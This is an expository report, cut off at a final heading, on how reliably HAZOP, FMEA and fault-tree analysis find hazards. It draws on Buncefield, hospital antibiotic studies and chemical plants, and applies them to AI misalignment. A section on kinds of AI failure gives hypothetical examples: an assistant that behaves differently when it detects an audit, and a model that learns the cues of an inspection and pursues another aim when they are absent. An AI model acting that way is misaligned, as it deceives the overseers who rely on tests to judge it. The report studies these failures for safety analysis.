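# How reliably structured hazard identification catches misalignment in AI systems

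## How the methods work and what it means for them to be reliable

Structured hazard identification is a family of methods for working out what could go wrong with a system before it does. A team follows fixed rules to examine the system one piece at a time and list its hazards, which are the conditions of the system that can lead to harm. The best-known methods are the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault-tree analysis. Chemical companies, aircraft makers, nuclear regulators and hospitals use one or more of them, and some engineers now apply them to AI systems.

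With AI, the main worry is often misalignment, which means that a system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. How reliably a team using one of these methods would catch it depends partly on whether different teams find the same hazards, and partly on whether the hazards they find are the ones the system really has.

Engineers design safeguards and tests for the hazards on the list, so a hazard that nobody lists gets neither, except by luck. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, illustrates the problem with an example. Suppose analysts consider only events with a probability of about one in a thousand or more, and each vulnerable part is given a backup. The calculated chance of failure drops to one in a million. But if the analysis left out events with a probability of one in ten thousand,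 those now dominate, and the system is a hundred times less safe than calculated. The handbook adds that when a reliability study produces a figure like 10^-16, the system will simply fail "in a way not considered".

### One tank, three methods

Tank 912 at Buncefield, a fuel depot in England, was filled with petrol from a pipeline. A gauge showed the level in the control room and sounded alarms as the petrol rose, so that an operator could stop the delivery. A separate switch higher up was meant to close the valve automatically if the petrol reached it. The tank overflowed in December 2005, causing a huge explosion and a fire that lasted five days. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the regulator's account of the causes, makes it possible to compare the methods with a real accident.

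HAZOP originated at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries and became standard after an explosion at a nylon-intermediate plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974. It starts from the design intention, which Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, define as the range of behaviour that the designer wants or specifies. The team then combines a guide word with a physical parameter to get a deviation from that intention. For example, MORE plus "flow" gives too much flow, and REVERSE plus "flow" gives flow in the wrong direction. Other guide words include NO, LESS, AS WELL AS and OTHER THAN.

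The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) describe how a study runs. Five to eight people with different skills review the plant's drawings, led by a chair who is independent of the operator. The designer explains one pipeline. The chair then takes the team through the guide words, and for each deviation the words suggest, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, and whether the existing safeguards are good enough. They note problems and leave most solutions for later. After the last guide word, they colour in that pipeline on the drawing and move to the next. The work gets tedious, so the guidelines recommend half-day sessions.

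For the tank, one row of the worksheet might look like this:

| Deviation | Causes | Consequences | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORE + level: petrol rises above the safe limit | Gauge sticks; operator misses the alarm | Petrol spills from the roof vents and may catch fire | Level alarms; independent high-level switch | Confirm that the switch works after every service |

A worksheet full of such rows can still be incomplete, because a guide word only supplies a question and somebody in the room has to think of the answer. Mocellin and colleagues argue that HAZOP rests on rules of thumb and that its formal structure gives practitioners a false sense that they have covered everything. Their view is more convincing than the New South Wales guidelines' claim that the guide words ensure that the questions "explore every conceivable way" in which operation could depart from the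 intention.

FMEA starts from a list of parts, or of steps in a process. For each one the team asks how it could fail and what the failure would do to the whole. Then comes the scoring. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe the usual scheme, with scores from 1 to 10 for severity, for probability and for detectability. The team multiplies the three scores into a "risk priority number". The detection scale runs in a direction that can confuse newcomers: in O'Reilly's *FMEA Severity, Occurrence, Detection Tables*, a 10 means that nobody ever notices the failure. Here is a row for the tank, with invented scores:

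| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level gauge | Sticks at one reading while the tank fills | No alarm sounds, and the operator lets the delivery run on | 9 | 4 | 8 | 288 |

The gauge gets an 8 for detection because a steady reading looks much like a quiet night. The final number deserves some suspicion because it is a product of ranks, and an 8 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 4. Shebl and colleagues also point out that the product can take only 120 different values between 1 and 1,000, and that small changes in the scores can change it by different amounts. If a second team raises the gauge's occurrence score by one point, to 5, the product rises from 288 to 360. If that team instead adds one point for severity, the product is 320. So two teams can agree completely about what may go wrong with the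 gauge and still give it different priorities.

A more basic limit is that FMEA considers failures one at a time. A stuck gauge or a failed switch looks tolerable if the other device is assumed to work, but at Buncefield both had failed. The New South Wales guidelines warn that the method is not effective at finding combinations of equipment failures that lead to accidents.

Fault-tree analysis is designed to handle combinations of causes. Analysts choose an unwanted event, the "top event", and work backwards to whatever could produce it. They connect events with AND gates, which require all the events below them to happen, and OR gates, which require only one.

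```
Tank overflows
└── AND
    ├── Nobody stops the delivery in time
    │   └── OR
    │       ├── Gauge sticks
    │       └── Operator misses the alarm
    └── High-level switch fails to close the valve
```

The analysts read the minimal cut sets off the tree. These are the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. The two here are a stuck gauge with a failed switch and a missed alarm with a failed switch. The number of minimal cut sets grows quickly. In *CORSICA Task 4.1 Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, Teikari (2014) analyzes a water tank with two pumps, either of which is sufficient, and four ways for each pump to fail. This small system has 16 minimal cut sets.

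Analysts with failure data can also calculate a probability. If each of the three basic events in the petrol tank's tree has a probability of one in a hundred during a given delivery, independently of the others, the chance of an overflow is about 0.02 × 0.01, or two in ten thousand. The actual switch on Tank 912 needed a padlock to hold a lever in the working position. The contractor's staff apparently took the padlock for an anti-tamper device and did not fit it, so the switch effectively did not work. With its probability of failure at 1 instead of 0.01, the chance of an overflow becomes two in a hundred. An analyst who had drawn this tree for Buncefield and assumed 0.01 for the switch would have calculated a chance a hundred times too low, even though the tree's gates were correct.

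To begin, HAZOP needs a stated intention, FMEA needs a list of parts or steps, and a fault tree needs a top event that somebody has already thought of. Vesely and colleagues write that a fault tree does not model all possible failures of a system, and that even under its top event it includes only the faults the analyst finds credible. This limitation matters little for some systems. The analysts of the Minuteman missile drew only three trees, one for each event they wanted to prevent (two of the events were an inadvertent programmed launch and an accidental ignition of the motor), and found that these took them through the whole system.

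Software is harder to analyse than hardware. Engineers learn a valve's failure modes from experience and from its manufacturer, but Teikari writes that the failure modes of software components are generally unknown. A trained AI model is presumably harder still. Its developers can list the training data, tools and interfaces, but they have no "goal" component to list. They can write down the goal they intended, but they don't know whether training produced it.

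### Agreement and correctness

Inter-team reliability is how closely the hazard lists of independent teams agree when they analyse the same system. Validity is how closely the listed hazards match those the system has. *Reliability and validity of risk analysis* (Aven and Heide, 2009) treats both as scientific requirements for risk analysis in general, but the two are easy to confuse.

Validity is the harder of the two to measure, because nobody has a true list of a system's hazards. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) discusses one substitute, the share of hazards in accident reports that the method had also found. The paper adds that even after a system has gone out of service, its accidents may not have revealed every hazard. A good score on this measure can therefore overstate the method's validity.

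Agreement needs only two lists. A simple measure is the overlap:

overlap = hazards found by both teams ÷ hazards found by either team

Caseley and colleagues had a rare chance to compare the hazards found by two contractors competing to supply the same piece of military equipment to the UK Ministry of Defence. Both contractors worked to the same user requirements and safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. Halfway through the assessment phase, one had 46 hazards and the other had 40, with 22 in common out of 64 different hazards, an overlap of 34%. At the end, they had 40 and 41, with 35 in common out of 46, an overlap of 76%.

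The rise is encouraging, but this was not a clean test of reliability. The contractors were designing different solutions, so some of their hazards should have differed. Between the two comparisons, the customer dropped some planned enhancements, and a different auditor made the second comparison. The level of agreement also depends on the measure used. At the end, each contractor had found at least 87% of all the hazards on the two lists, while the 76% figure comes from the same data.

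The measured overlap between two hazard lists also depends on how someone decides which entries match. One contractor wrote "exposure to excessive noise" and the other "high audible noise level". The auditors counted these as the same hazard, although the second could also cover an enemy hearing the vehicle. One list had "human error" where the other had three entries, for stressful working conditions, inadequate training and inadequate electronic manuals, which could count as one match, three or none. Vague entries are the easiest to match, so two teams can raise their overlap by being less specific. Teams may also disagree about a hazard they both list. The contractors gave the same severity to only 23 of their 35 shared hazards, and for two of them one contractor chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Differences in design explained most of the larger gaps in severity.

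If two teams study the same system and each finds real hazards that the other missed, both lists are incomplete, and the counts can help estimate how many hazards remain unfound. High overlap between the lists, however, does not show that they are complete. Teams read the same drawings, learn from the same textbooks and remember the same accidents, so they can all miss the same hazard for the same reason, and comparing their lists will not reveal it.

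For example, the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's initial report (2006) found that safety and planning assumptions at depots like Buncefield had been based on fires in pools of spilled liquid, contained by the walls around the tanks. Nobody had considered a huge vapour cloud from a storage tank credible enough to include in land-use planning. On the night of the accident, petrol overflowed from the top of Tank 912, broke into droplets as it fell and evaporated. The vapour cloud spread over the walls and off the site, reaching about 360 metres across before it exploded and injured more than 40 people.

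If ten HAZOP teams had studied that tank in 2004, all working from the industry's assumption, all ten would probably have written "pool fire" as the consequence of MORE plus "level". Their overlap on that point would have been perfect. Nobody ran this experiment, and the Board was describing planning assumptions rather than the worksheets of separate teams.

### Four kinds of AI failure

Studies in hospitals and industrial plants have measured how much teams agree. There seems to be no such study for misalignment, so any judgement about AI has to come from working through particular failures and asking what a team could have written down beforehand. Four kinds of failure matter most here, and the examples are kept simple.

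Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system that behaved well in training keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the intended one. For example, a warehouse robot might learn to carry parcels to the loading bay in buildings where the bay always has a yellow door. In a new building where the yellow door belongs to the boiler room, the robot still carries parcels quickly and without dropping them, but it delivers them to the boiler room.

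In deceptive misalignment, a system hides unintended aims by behaving well when it expects to be checked. For example, a purchasing assistant might steer orders towards one supplier, except when an order looks like part of an audit.

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after developers train a model on a narrow task. For example, after they train it to write insecure code, it begins to give dangerous health advice.

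In an emergent agentic failure, harm arises from how an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) interacts with tools, people, other agents or its surroundings, and no single part is broken. For example, two agents can each do what their users asked and still cause important files to be deleted. One moves the files to a temporary folder for safekeeping, and the other, told to free up disk space, empties all temporary folders.

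These categories can overlap, since a model that turns harmful after narrow training may also hide it. The robot and the purchasing assistant still need separate treatment because they call for different tests. Trying the robot in a building where the yellow door leads somewhere else is enough to reveal its misalignment, but the purchasing assistant may pass every test that it recognises as a test.

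None of the four requires a component to break, so FMEA seems more likely to catch them if the team lists steps instead of parts. Teikari distinguishes FMEA of a product from FMEA of the process of designing, building and maintaining it. A team that went through the robot's training step by step would come to "choose the training buildings" and could ask how that step might fail. A careful person might answer that all the buildings have the same colour of door, but could easily miss this because the buildings have so many things in common.

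### Class, mechanism, test

Suppose a team runs a HAZOP on an AI model, and someone combines the guide word OTHER THAN with "goal" to write "The model pursues a goal other than the intended one." This takes ten seconds and would apply equally well to any model ever trained. Simply recording whether the team caught the misalignment would leave out too much, so later sections use the finer scale below. The scale was devised for this report and is not established in the safety literature.

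| Level | What the team achieves | For the tank | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Names the general kind of failure | The tank may overflow | The model may deceive us |
| Mechanism | Describes how and when it would arise | The gauge sticks during a delivery while the switch is dead, because no padlock holds its lever | Training rewards good behaviour under inspection; the model picks up the signs of an inspection and follows another aim when they are absent |
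| Test | Prescribes a check that would reveal it | After every service, inspect the lever and the padlock | Give the model matching tasks with and without those signs, and compare its behaviour |

The entry "The model may deceive us" reaches only the first level. It doesn't specify what the model would be trying to achieve, when it would act or how it would know that nobody was watching. No observation could count against it, and an engineer assigned to address it would have nothing specific to do. The entry in the row below may be wrong, but it is specific enough that an engineer could derive a test from it almost directly.

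The gap between identifying a class of hazard and identifying its mechanism matters in practice, even in a mature industry. According to the Buncefield Board, the regulator and the site's operators had considered a cloud of flammable vapour at the gantry where road tankers load, but judged that it would threaten the neighbours less than a large pool fire. They had therefore recorded the class of hazard, but not the mechanism by which petrol falling from an overfilled tank forms a far larger cloud.

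Hindsight makes the upper levels look easy. The padlock is in the table only because investigators spent more than four years on the accident. A fair grader of any past case credits a team only with what it could have written from the information available at the time. Deciding what that includes takes judgement, so graders may disagree.

Testing a safeguard does not guarantee safety either. Technicians periodically tested the high-level switch on Tank 912, but they had no padlock to hold its lever in place. Each test therefore left the lever either in the position that disabled the switch or free to drop into it. The test for a deceptive model has a different weakness, because it works only if the testers have correctly guessed which cues the model responds to.

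## Two hospital teams apply FMEA to the same two drugs

Vancomycin and gentamicin are antibiotics that hospital patients receive through a vein. Too much of either can damage the kidneys or the hearing, and too little leaves the infection untreated, so staff measure the drug in the patient's blood and adjust the dose. This process involves doctors, nurses, pharmacists, the people who take blood and a laboratory, so it can go wrong at many points.

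*Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010) tested the method on these drugs. A literature search had found no study of whether FMEA was reliable or valid in healthcare, although American hospitals already had to carry out such analyses. Shebl recruited fourteen staff from two teaching hospitals in one London trust and split them into two teams of seven, mostly by availability. The hospitals shared one set of antibiotic guidelines.

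Team 1 had two microbiologists, two pharmacists, a nurse, a risk manager and a laboratory manager. Team 2 had a respiratory consultant, four pharmacists and two nurses. Each team held four 90-minute meetings. Both had the same two facilitators, heard the same introduction and worked between the same first and last steps of the process. None of the fourteen members had taken part in an FMEA before, so their results may be a poor guide to how professional analysts of chemical or nuclear plants would perform.

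The teams began by mapping the process, and their maps largely agreed. Team 1 drew eight main steps with 23 smaller ones, and Team 2 drew ten with 29. Both covered prescribing, giving and monitoring the drug. The differences reflected who was on each team. Team 1, which included a laboratory manager, made laboratory analysis a separate step, while Team 2, which included four pharmacists, listed a pharmacy review twice. Shebl had also shadowed pharmacists on the wards for two weeks and drawn a separate flowchart, and its main steps matched those of both teams.

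### How far the lists agreed

Each team then listed 50 potential failures, and Shebl found 17 on both lists. Both lists included the wrong dose, the wrong patient, the wrong label on a blood sample and the wrong diluent (the fluid a nurse dissolves the drug in).

Shebl reports 17% agreement, dividing the 17 shared failures by the 100 entries on the two lists. Two identical lists would score only 50% on that measure, because each shared failure takes up two of the 100 entries. The lists contain 50 + 50 − 17 = 83 different failures, and the teams shared 17 of them, or about 20%. That is the figure to compare with the 34% and 76% for the two military contractors.

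The 20% overlap depends on who matches the entries. Shebl paired one entry from Team 1, about not finding a doctor to write the prescription, with three from Team 2 about doctors failing to write one. Yet the full worksheets also contain similar pairs that are not among the 17. Team 1 listed "not following a treatment protocol at all" and "not following the right treatment protocol", and Team 2 listed almost the same two failures under an earlier step. Team 1 also listed doctors not considering kidney function when prescribing, and Team 2 listed kidney function "checked but not related to drug prescribing". Adding these three pairs raises the overlap to 20 out of 80, or 25%, which is still low for colleagues who work under the same guidelines.

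The teams agreed no better on causes, with 10 in common out of 43 different ones, or on remedies, with 9 in common out of 56. The shared causes included lack of time, lack of knowledge and poor communication, which are general enough to apply to most workplaces.

### Scores that point in different directions

The two teams did not give any of the 17 shared failures the same risk priority number. Team 1's numbers ranged from 12 to 168, and Team 2's from 32 to 576. Team 1 gave its lowest number, 12, to administering the drug to the wrong patient. Team 2 gave the same failure 168, equal to Team 1's highest number.

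Hospitals often act only on failures that score above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 200, a hospital that relied on Team 1 would have no failures to act on, while one that relied on Team 2 would have 32. The teams would also disagree if the hospital acted on the top five failures instead, because their lists have none in common. Team 1 worried most about unclear changes to prescriptions, unmonitored treatment changes and blood results that never reached the doctor, while Team 2 worried most about nurses giving doses at the wrong time or rate.

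Much of the gap comes from the detection scores. Team 2's risk priority numbers add up to more than three times Team 1's, but the ratio falls to about 1.7 without the detection scores. Some of the rest may come from the teams' temperaments, since Shebl found Team 1 relaxed and quick to agree, while four pharmacists and a very vocal consultant dominated Team 2.

The teams also guessed at frequencies that nobody had measured. Team 1 scored the chance that a patient's drug chart would lack monitoring instructions at about 1 in 15,000. Shebl checked 68 charts and found that 10 lacked them.

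Better guesses would not rescue the risk priority number, though, since it would still be a product of ranks. Multiplying ranks can produce an order that depends on how strict the scorer is, as an example from Shebl's thesis shows:

| | Severity, probability, detection | Product | Same scores, each one point higher | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A | 1, 5, 5 | 25 | 2, 6, 6 | 72 |
| Failure B | 3, 3, 3 | 27 | 4, 4, 4 | 64 |

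The lenient team would fix B first and the strict team would fix A first, although both teams rank the two failures identically on every scale. Multiplying the scores is still common. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covers 62 studies, 48 of which used FMEA, and describes this multiplication, followed by a cut-off, as the normal procedure.

### Estimating what neither team found

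If two lists of 50 share only 17 failures, there are probably others that neither team found. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count animals that they cannot all see. Their solution, called capture-recapture, has spread to public health, and *No one data source captures all*, a study of maternal deaths in Indonesia, gives the formula:

total = (number on list 1 × number on list 2) ÷ number on both lists

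Team 2 found 17 of Team 1's 50 failures, or 34%. If Team 1's list is a fair sample of all the failures, then Team 2 found about 34% of the total. Team 2 listed 50 failures, so the total would be about 147. Together the teams found 83 of these, or 56%, and both missed about 64.

Chance can affect an estimate based on numbers this small. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, which estimates how many cases two reporting systems missed, uses a version of the formula that corrects for small samples. For Shebl's teams, this version gives a total of about 144 failures, with a 95% interval from roughly 100 to 185. The two teams may therefore have found anywhere from less than half to about four fifths of the failures.

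That interval accounts for chance but not for errors in the assumptions, which could be wrong in at least two ways. If the matcher misses pairs because of their wording, the count of shared failures is too low and the estimated total is too high. Adding the three extra pairs from the worksheets lowers the estimated total from 147 to 125 and raises the share found from 56% to 64%.

Differences in visibility have the opposite effect. The formula assumes that every failure is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* addresses the same problem in whooping cough, where doctors are less likely to test for and report mild cases, by estimating only a lower bound on the number of cases.

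To see how large this error can be, suppose the antibiotic process has 125 conspicuous failures, each of which a team has a 37% chance of finding, and 200 obscure ones, each of which it has a 2% chance of finding. An average team would list about 46 conspicuous failures and 4 obscure ones, 50 in all. Two teams would have about 17 in common, nearly all conspicuous. Shebl observed the same list size and overlap, so the formula would again give a total of 147, but the true total would be 325.

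Nobody knows whether the real process looks like that. The error from visibility is more worrying than the one from matching, because the lists contain almost no trace of the obscure failures, while anybody with the worksheets can recheck the matching.

### What more teams would add

One response is to use more teams. If each team independently finds a particular hazard with probability p, the chance that at least one of n teams finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

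| Chance that one team finds the hazard | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Extra teams are worthwhile for a hazard of average visibility in Shebl's study (the top row), which five teams would probably find. But even ten teams would miss an obscure hazard from the third row more than four times out of five. It would take about a hundred teams to have the same chance of finding it as five teams have of finding the average hazard. Each of Shebl's teams used 42 person-hours in meetings alone, so a hundred teams would use 4,200, or more than two years of one person's working time.

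The table also overstates the benefit of adding teams, because it treats them as independent. Teams with the same training and guidelines are not independent, so the fifth team adds less than the formula predicts. The bottom row shows the extreme case, in which every team misses the hazard for the same reason.

### The missed doses

Shebl's two teams seem to have had a shared blind spot of this kind. Shebl and colleagues compared the lists with the trust's own incident database for January 2006 to January 2009, where they found 22 relevant incidents with the two drugs. Thirteen were of types that at least one team had listed. Of the other nine, two involved a prescription for the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein. The remaining seven were doses that patients should have received and did not. (Shebl's thesis has slightly different totals, with 14 of 23 incidents on the lists,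 but the same nine missing.)

The most commonly reported failure with these drugs was on neither team's list. One report describes how it can happen. A patient was due vancomycin at eight in the morning, after a blood test. At eleven a pharmacist noticed the drug still in the treatment area and the chart unsigned, and asked a nurse to hold the dose until somebody had taken the blood. The nurse replied that the patient had already had it, but the patient had actually received a different antibiotic. By then the porters had come to take the patient to the operating theatre. Vancomycin has to be infused over 100 minutes, so there was no time to give it and the patient missed the dose.

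Both teams knew that doses are sometimes missed. Team 1 wrote that muddled changes on a chart could result in "no dose given at all", and Team 2 that a mix-up between two patients might make one of them miss a dose. But both teams put this in the effects column and neither entered a missed dose as a failure, so it never got its own causes, score or remedy. Team 2 came closest by listing delays in giving the next dose while staff wait for a blood result. That is one way a dose can be missed, but it doesn't cover the patient who went to theatre.

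It is unclear why both teams left it out. Perhaps they asked how a nurse could administer the drug badly (wrong time, wrong rate, wrong patient) but not what would happen if the nurse didn't administer it. A HAZOP team would have had to ask that question, because NO is one of HAZOP's guide words, but nobody has tried a HAZOP on this process to check.

Outside reviewers did not notice the gap either. Shebl asked 56 other staff to check the results, and three consultants replied, but none of their comments mentions a missed dose. The one who read Team 2's list could not "think of any processes/risks that have not been addressed". One of the two who read Team 1's list complained that it left out the most common failing, that staff do not record when they took a blood sample and when they gave the last dose, which makes the result hard to interpret. Team 2 had listed inaccurate results from unrecorded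 sample times, so having a second team did help with that problem.

Shebl and colleagues acknowledge that the incident database is a weak standard for comparison. They cite a study in which a hospital reporting system picked up only about 6% of the harmful events found by a review of patients' records. Missed doses may also be easier to notice than errors of judgement, which would exaggerate their share of the reports. But under-reporting cannot explain why both lists omitted a failure that staff reported seven times, and there may also be other failures that were neither listed nor reported.

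The similarity between the incident figure (13 out of 22, or 59%) and the capture-recapture estimate (56%) is probably luck rather than confirmation of the estimate. The 59% is a share of incidents, and the nine unlisted incidents belong to only two types of failure.

Most of the evidence on validity concerns hazards that the teams missed, but Shebl also checked some that they had listed. Over 26 days in the hospital laboratory and on the wards, she followed 109 patients and found that the listed monitoring failures she looked for did occur, even where the teams' scores for them were very inaccurate.

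### A pharmacy in Colombo and a clinic in London

Two later studies give some idea of whether Shebl's 20% is typical.

| Setting | Comparison | Size of lists | On both lists | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics in a London trust | Two teams, same method | 50 and 50 | 17 | 20% |
| Hospital pharmacy in Colombo | Two teams, same method | 34 and 32, after merging similar entries | 24 | 57% |
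| Blood-thinner clinics in London | Two teams, different methods | 61 and 72 | 16 or 17 | 14%, or 28% with partial matches |

In *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021) had two teams of pharmacists analyse how a teaching hospital in Sri Lanka dispenses medicines to outpatients. The teams listed 48 and 42 failures. The paper gives 69 of these 90 as common to both teams, a figure that counts entries on both lists. Its table of distinct failures has 24 that both teams found, 10 that only Team A found and 8 that only Team B found, an overlap of 57%.

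Anjalee and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that FMEA is reliable. They may be right, but the teams already had a lot in common. All thirteen members were pharmacists in the same department and had attended the same medication safety workshop five months earlier, and one researcher facilitated every meeting. The process was also simpler, because a single pharmacist handled each prescription from start to finish.

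For the Colombo study, the capture-recapture formula estimates a total of 34 × 32 ÷ 24, or about 45 failures. By that estimate, the teams found 93% of them, or 42. But the formula requires independent lists, and these were hardly independent. Anjalee and colleagues did not compare the lists with incident reports, so there is no way to tell how much of the 93% reflects completeness and how much reflects similarity. Both teams did list a pharmacist accidentally leaving out some of the medicines on a long prescription, so FMEA teams can think of omissions.

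Even these like-minded teams gave different scores. Team A assigned a risk priority number of 36 to a pharmacist copying the wrong dose onto a label, while Team B assigned it a 6, on a scale that goes up to 100.

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods on the same group of London clinics, where pharmacists monitor patients taking the blood-thinning drug warfarin. One team of five spent six hours using a healthcare version of FMEA. A matched team of five spent two hours using the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator goes through the process asking "what if" questions. Both teams had the same facilitators and the same diagram of the clinic's tasks.

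The FMEA team found 72 risks and the SWIFT team found 61. Only 17 of the SWIFT team's risks had a full match on the FMEA team's list, and another 11 had a partial match. None of the twelve risks the FMEA team rated most serious had a full match. The workshops differed in both people and method, so nobody can say which caused the disagreement. Matching was difficult here too. The two researchers who compared the lists at first agreed only moderately on what counted as a match (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so they added a category for partial matches.

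Potts and colleagues made their own capture-recapture estimate of 190 risks, counting partial matches as half. By that estimate, the two workshops together found about 58% of the risks. But the estimate leaves out risks that neither workshop was likely to find, and the clinics had been studied closely enough to identify some of these. Investigations of past incidents had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a key problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. Neither team mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinics take blood. The FMEA team raised patients' understanding of their treatment but "parked" the subject because it did not fit the procedure, and little of it reached the final list.

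The reason for the blind spot is easier to identify here than in Shebl's study. Both teams worked from a diagram that covered only tasks under the service's own control, so it had no box for a letter going astray between the clinic and a family doctor. Ten more teams using the same diagram would probably have missed this failure too. Potts and colleagues suggest recording issues that seem out of scope and regularly reviewing whether the scope should change, which would at least have kept the subject that was set aside from being forgotten.

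### The case for using FMEA anyway

People who take part in an FMEA tend to think well of it. Ten of the eleven members of Shebl's teams who answered a questionnaire at the end called it useful, provided that the hospital acted on the recommendations. All thirteen pharmacists in Colombo thought it an effective way to analyse their work, though twelve also said that the failures identified and the scores given depended on the individuals' experience. Their hospital began improving its labels and reorganising its dispensing tables straight away.

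Shebl also analysed interviews with staff at 21 British hospital trusts in a national safety programme that required an FMEA. Seven of the trusts did more than the programme required, which suggests that they found it useful. But one director of pharmacy said that they had "wasted a lot of time" on it, and a chief pharmacist ended up doing the scoring alone because the team kept arguing about whether the scores were valid.

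Shebl and colleagues conclude that FMEA helps people from different professions understand a process, but that hospitals should not rely on it alone to decide what to fix. Their results support both conclusions, since the process maps agreed with each other and with what Shebl saw on the wards, while the lists of failures and the scores varied. A nurse who learns what happens to a blood sample after it leaves the ward benefits even if the risk priority number is meaningless. But the list of failures can still be incomplete, and a hospital that treats it as complete may be worse off than one that knows it is partial.

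They advise dropping the preoccupation with numbers and giving teams sources besides their own experience, such as audits and incident reports. This advice would probably have worked for the missed doses, since a search of the trust's own database was enough to reveal them. It helps much less when a team's system is too new to have a record of incidents.

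## Several teams analyse the same chemical and nuclear plants

Shebl's hospital teams were new to FMEA, but chemical companies have people who do hazard studies for a living. A company that runs the same process at several sites may have a separate study from each. Schmidt and Herbig (2019), in *PHAs at Identical Plants*, compared the HAZOPs for two such processes. PHA, or process hazard analysis, is a general term for HAZOP and similar studies. Hazards recognised at only one site were about as common as hazards recognised at every site.

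Their conference abstract gives no counts, and very different situations could produce this result. If there are three sites and every hazard is equally easy to find, each site must find about 63% of the hazards. Any two lists then overlap by about 46% (those of the two London hospital teams overlapped by 20%), and only about 5% of the hazards appear on no list. But the same result could arise if every site finds the same 24 obvious hazards and has a 10% chance of finding each of 100 others. About 24 hazards would then appear on all three lists and about 24 on only one, but 73 of the 124 would appear on none. The number of hazards found by exactly two sites would distinguish the two situations, since it would be nearly half of all listed hazards in the first and about three hazards in the second.

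Some of the differences were probably legitimate. Schmidt and Herbig acknowledge that "identical" facilities rarely are, so a hazard on one list may exist only at that site. Companies also record their findings differently. In *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten operating companies and found that a large majority had modified the standard industry guidelines in their own ways. Some wrote an entry for every guide word, even when the team found no hazard. Others wrote down only the items that called for action, so they kept no record of hazards that the team discussed and considered well protected. Comparing a list of one kind with a list of the other would exaggerate how much the teams disagreed.

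Rushton and colleagues also noticed a tendency to study one of a set of similar installations and treat that as enough for all of them. They object that a difference between installations can be significant without being large or obvious. Schmidt and Herbig's result adds the objection that a company studying only one site would miss any hazard that only teams at the other sites would have recognised. A cheap remedy is for the sites to compare their studies. In *The Benefits of Comparing Similar Hazards across 'Sister' Plants*, Downes (2008) reports that the chemical company FMC gained substantially from doing this, starting with its hydrogen peroxide plants. Each site can learn about hazards the others found, but comparison won't reveal hazards they all missed.

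### Seven teams and one ammonia store

The ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001, had seven professional teams from six European countries analyse the same ammonia store, which supplied a fertiliser factory (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*). The teams included a British regulator, a consultancy, several research institutes and a university.

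Ammonia is a toxic gas at ordinary temperatures, and this site stored it as a liquid. One steel tank inside a concrete wall held up to 15,000 tonnes cooled to −33 °C, and ten smaller tanks held up to 100 tonnes each under pressure. Ammonia arrived by ship, truck and pipeline, so the site also had unloading arms (the jointed pipes that connect a ship or truck to the plant) and long runs of pipework.

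Each team chose its own methods. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) lists HAZOP, the what-if technique SWIFT, checklists based on past accidents, and a diagram that, like a fault tree, works backwards from an unwanted event. The teams' scenarios differed substantially in detail, but all seven teams identified the most important hazardous events.

This result is more encouraging than anything in the hospital studies. If professionals from different countries find the same major hazards using different methods, a company that can afford only one team has some reason to trust that team's findings.

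The conditions were favourable, though. All the teams received the same documents, went on the same two-day visit and saw the same answers from the plant's staff. They agreed on common assumptions and discussed their findings at workshops. Scientists understand most of what ammonia does when it escapes, and some of the checklists came straight from earlier accidents. The teams had only one dangerous substance to consider, in a limited number of places. A team that went along the drawing asking "what if this breaks?" at every tank, pipe and unloading arm would probably find most of the major hazards within a few hours.

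Teams can also agree on the class of a major hazard but disagree on its mechanism. The teams that analysed a "catastrophic rupture" of the big refrigerated tank considered at least three different accidents. Some assumed that all the ammonia went into the air at once. Others assumed that the steel tank broke but the concrete wall held the liquid, so that only vapour escaped through the damaged roof. One team assumed that 40% of the roof failed. Someone comparing the headings on their lists would count all of these as the same hazard.

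Lauridsen and colleagues warn in a footnote that the agreement concerned the scenarios that matter for calculating the risk to people near the plant. They consider it misleading to extend the finding to accident prevention, because the methods differ greatly in how well they identify hazards and preventive measures. An engineer deciding where to put an extra valve needs the details on which the teams differed.

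The seven teams also judged which accidents were most likely. Six calculated frequencies and ranked the accidents in broadly the same order. Four of the six ranked a failure of the ship's unloading arm as most likely, and all six ranked a bursting truck tank as least likely or close to it. The seventh team instead counted barriers, the independent things that would have to fail before an accident could happen. It ranked a bursting truck tank among the most likely accidents, because one or two failures were enough to cause it, and a failure of the ship's arm among the least likely, because that took more than three. This reversed the usual order because the count ignored how strong each barrier was, and one thick steel wall may protect people better than four unreliable alarms.

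### How often a pipe breaks

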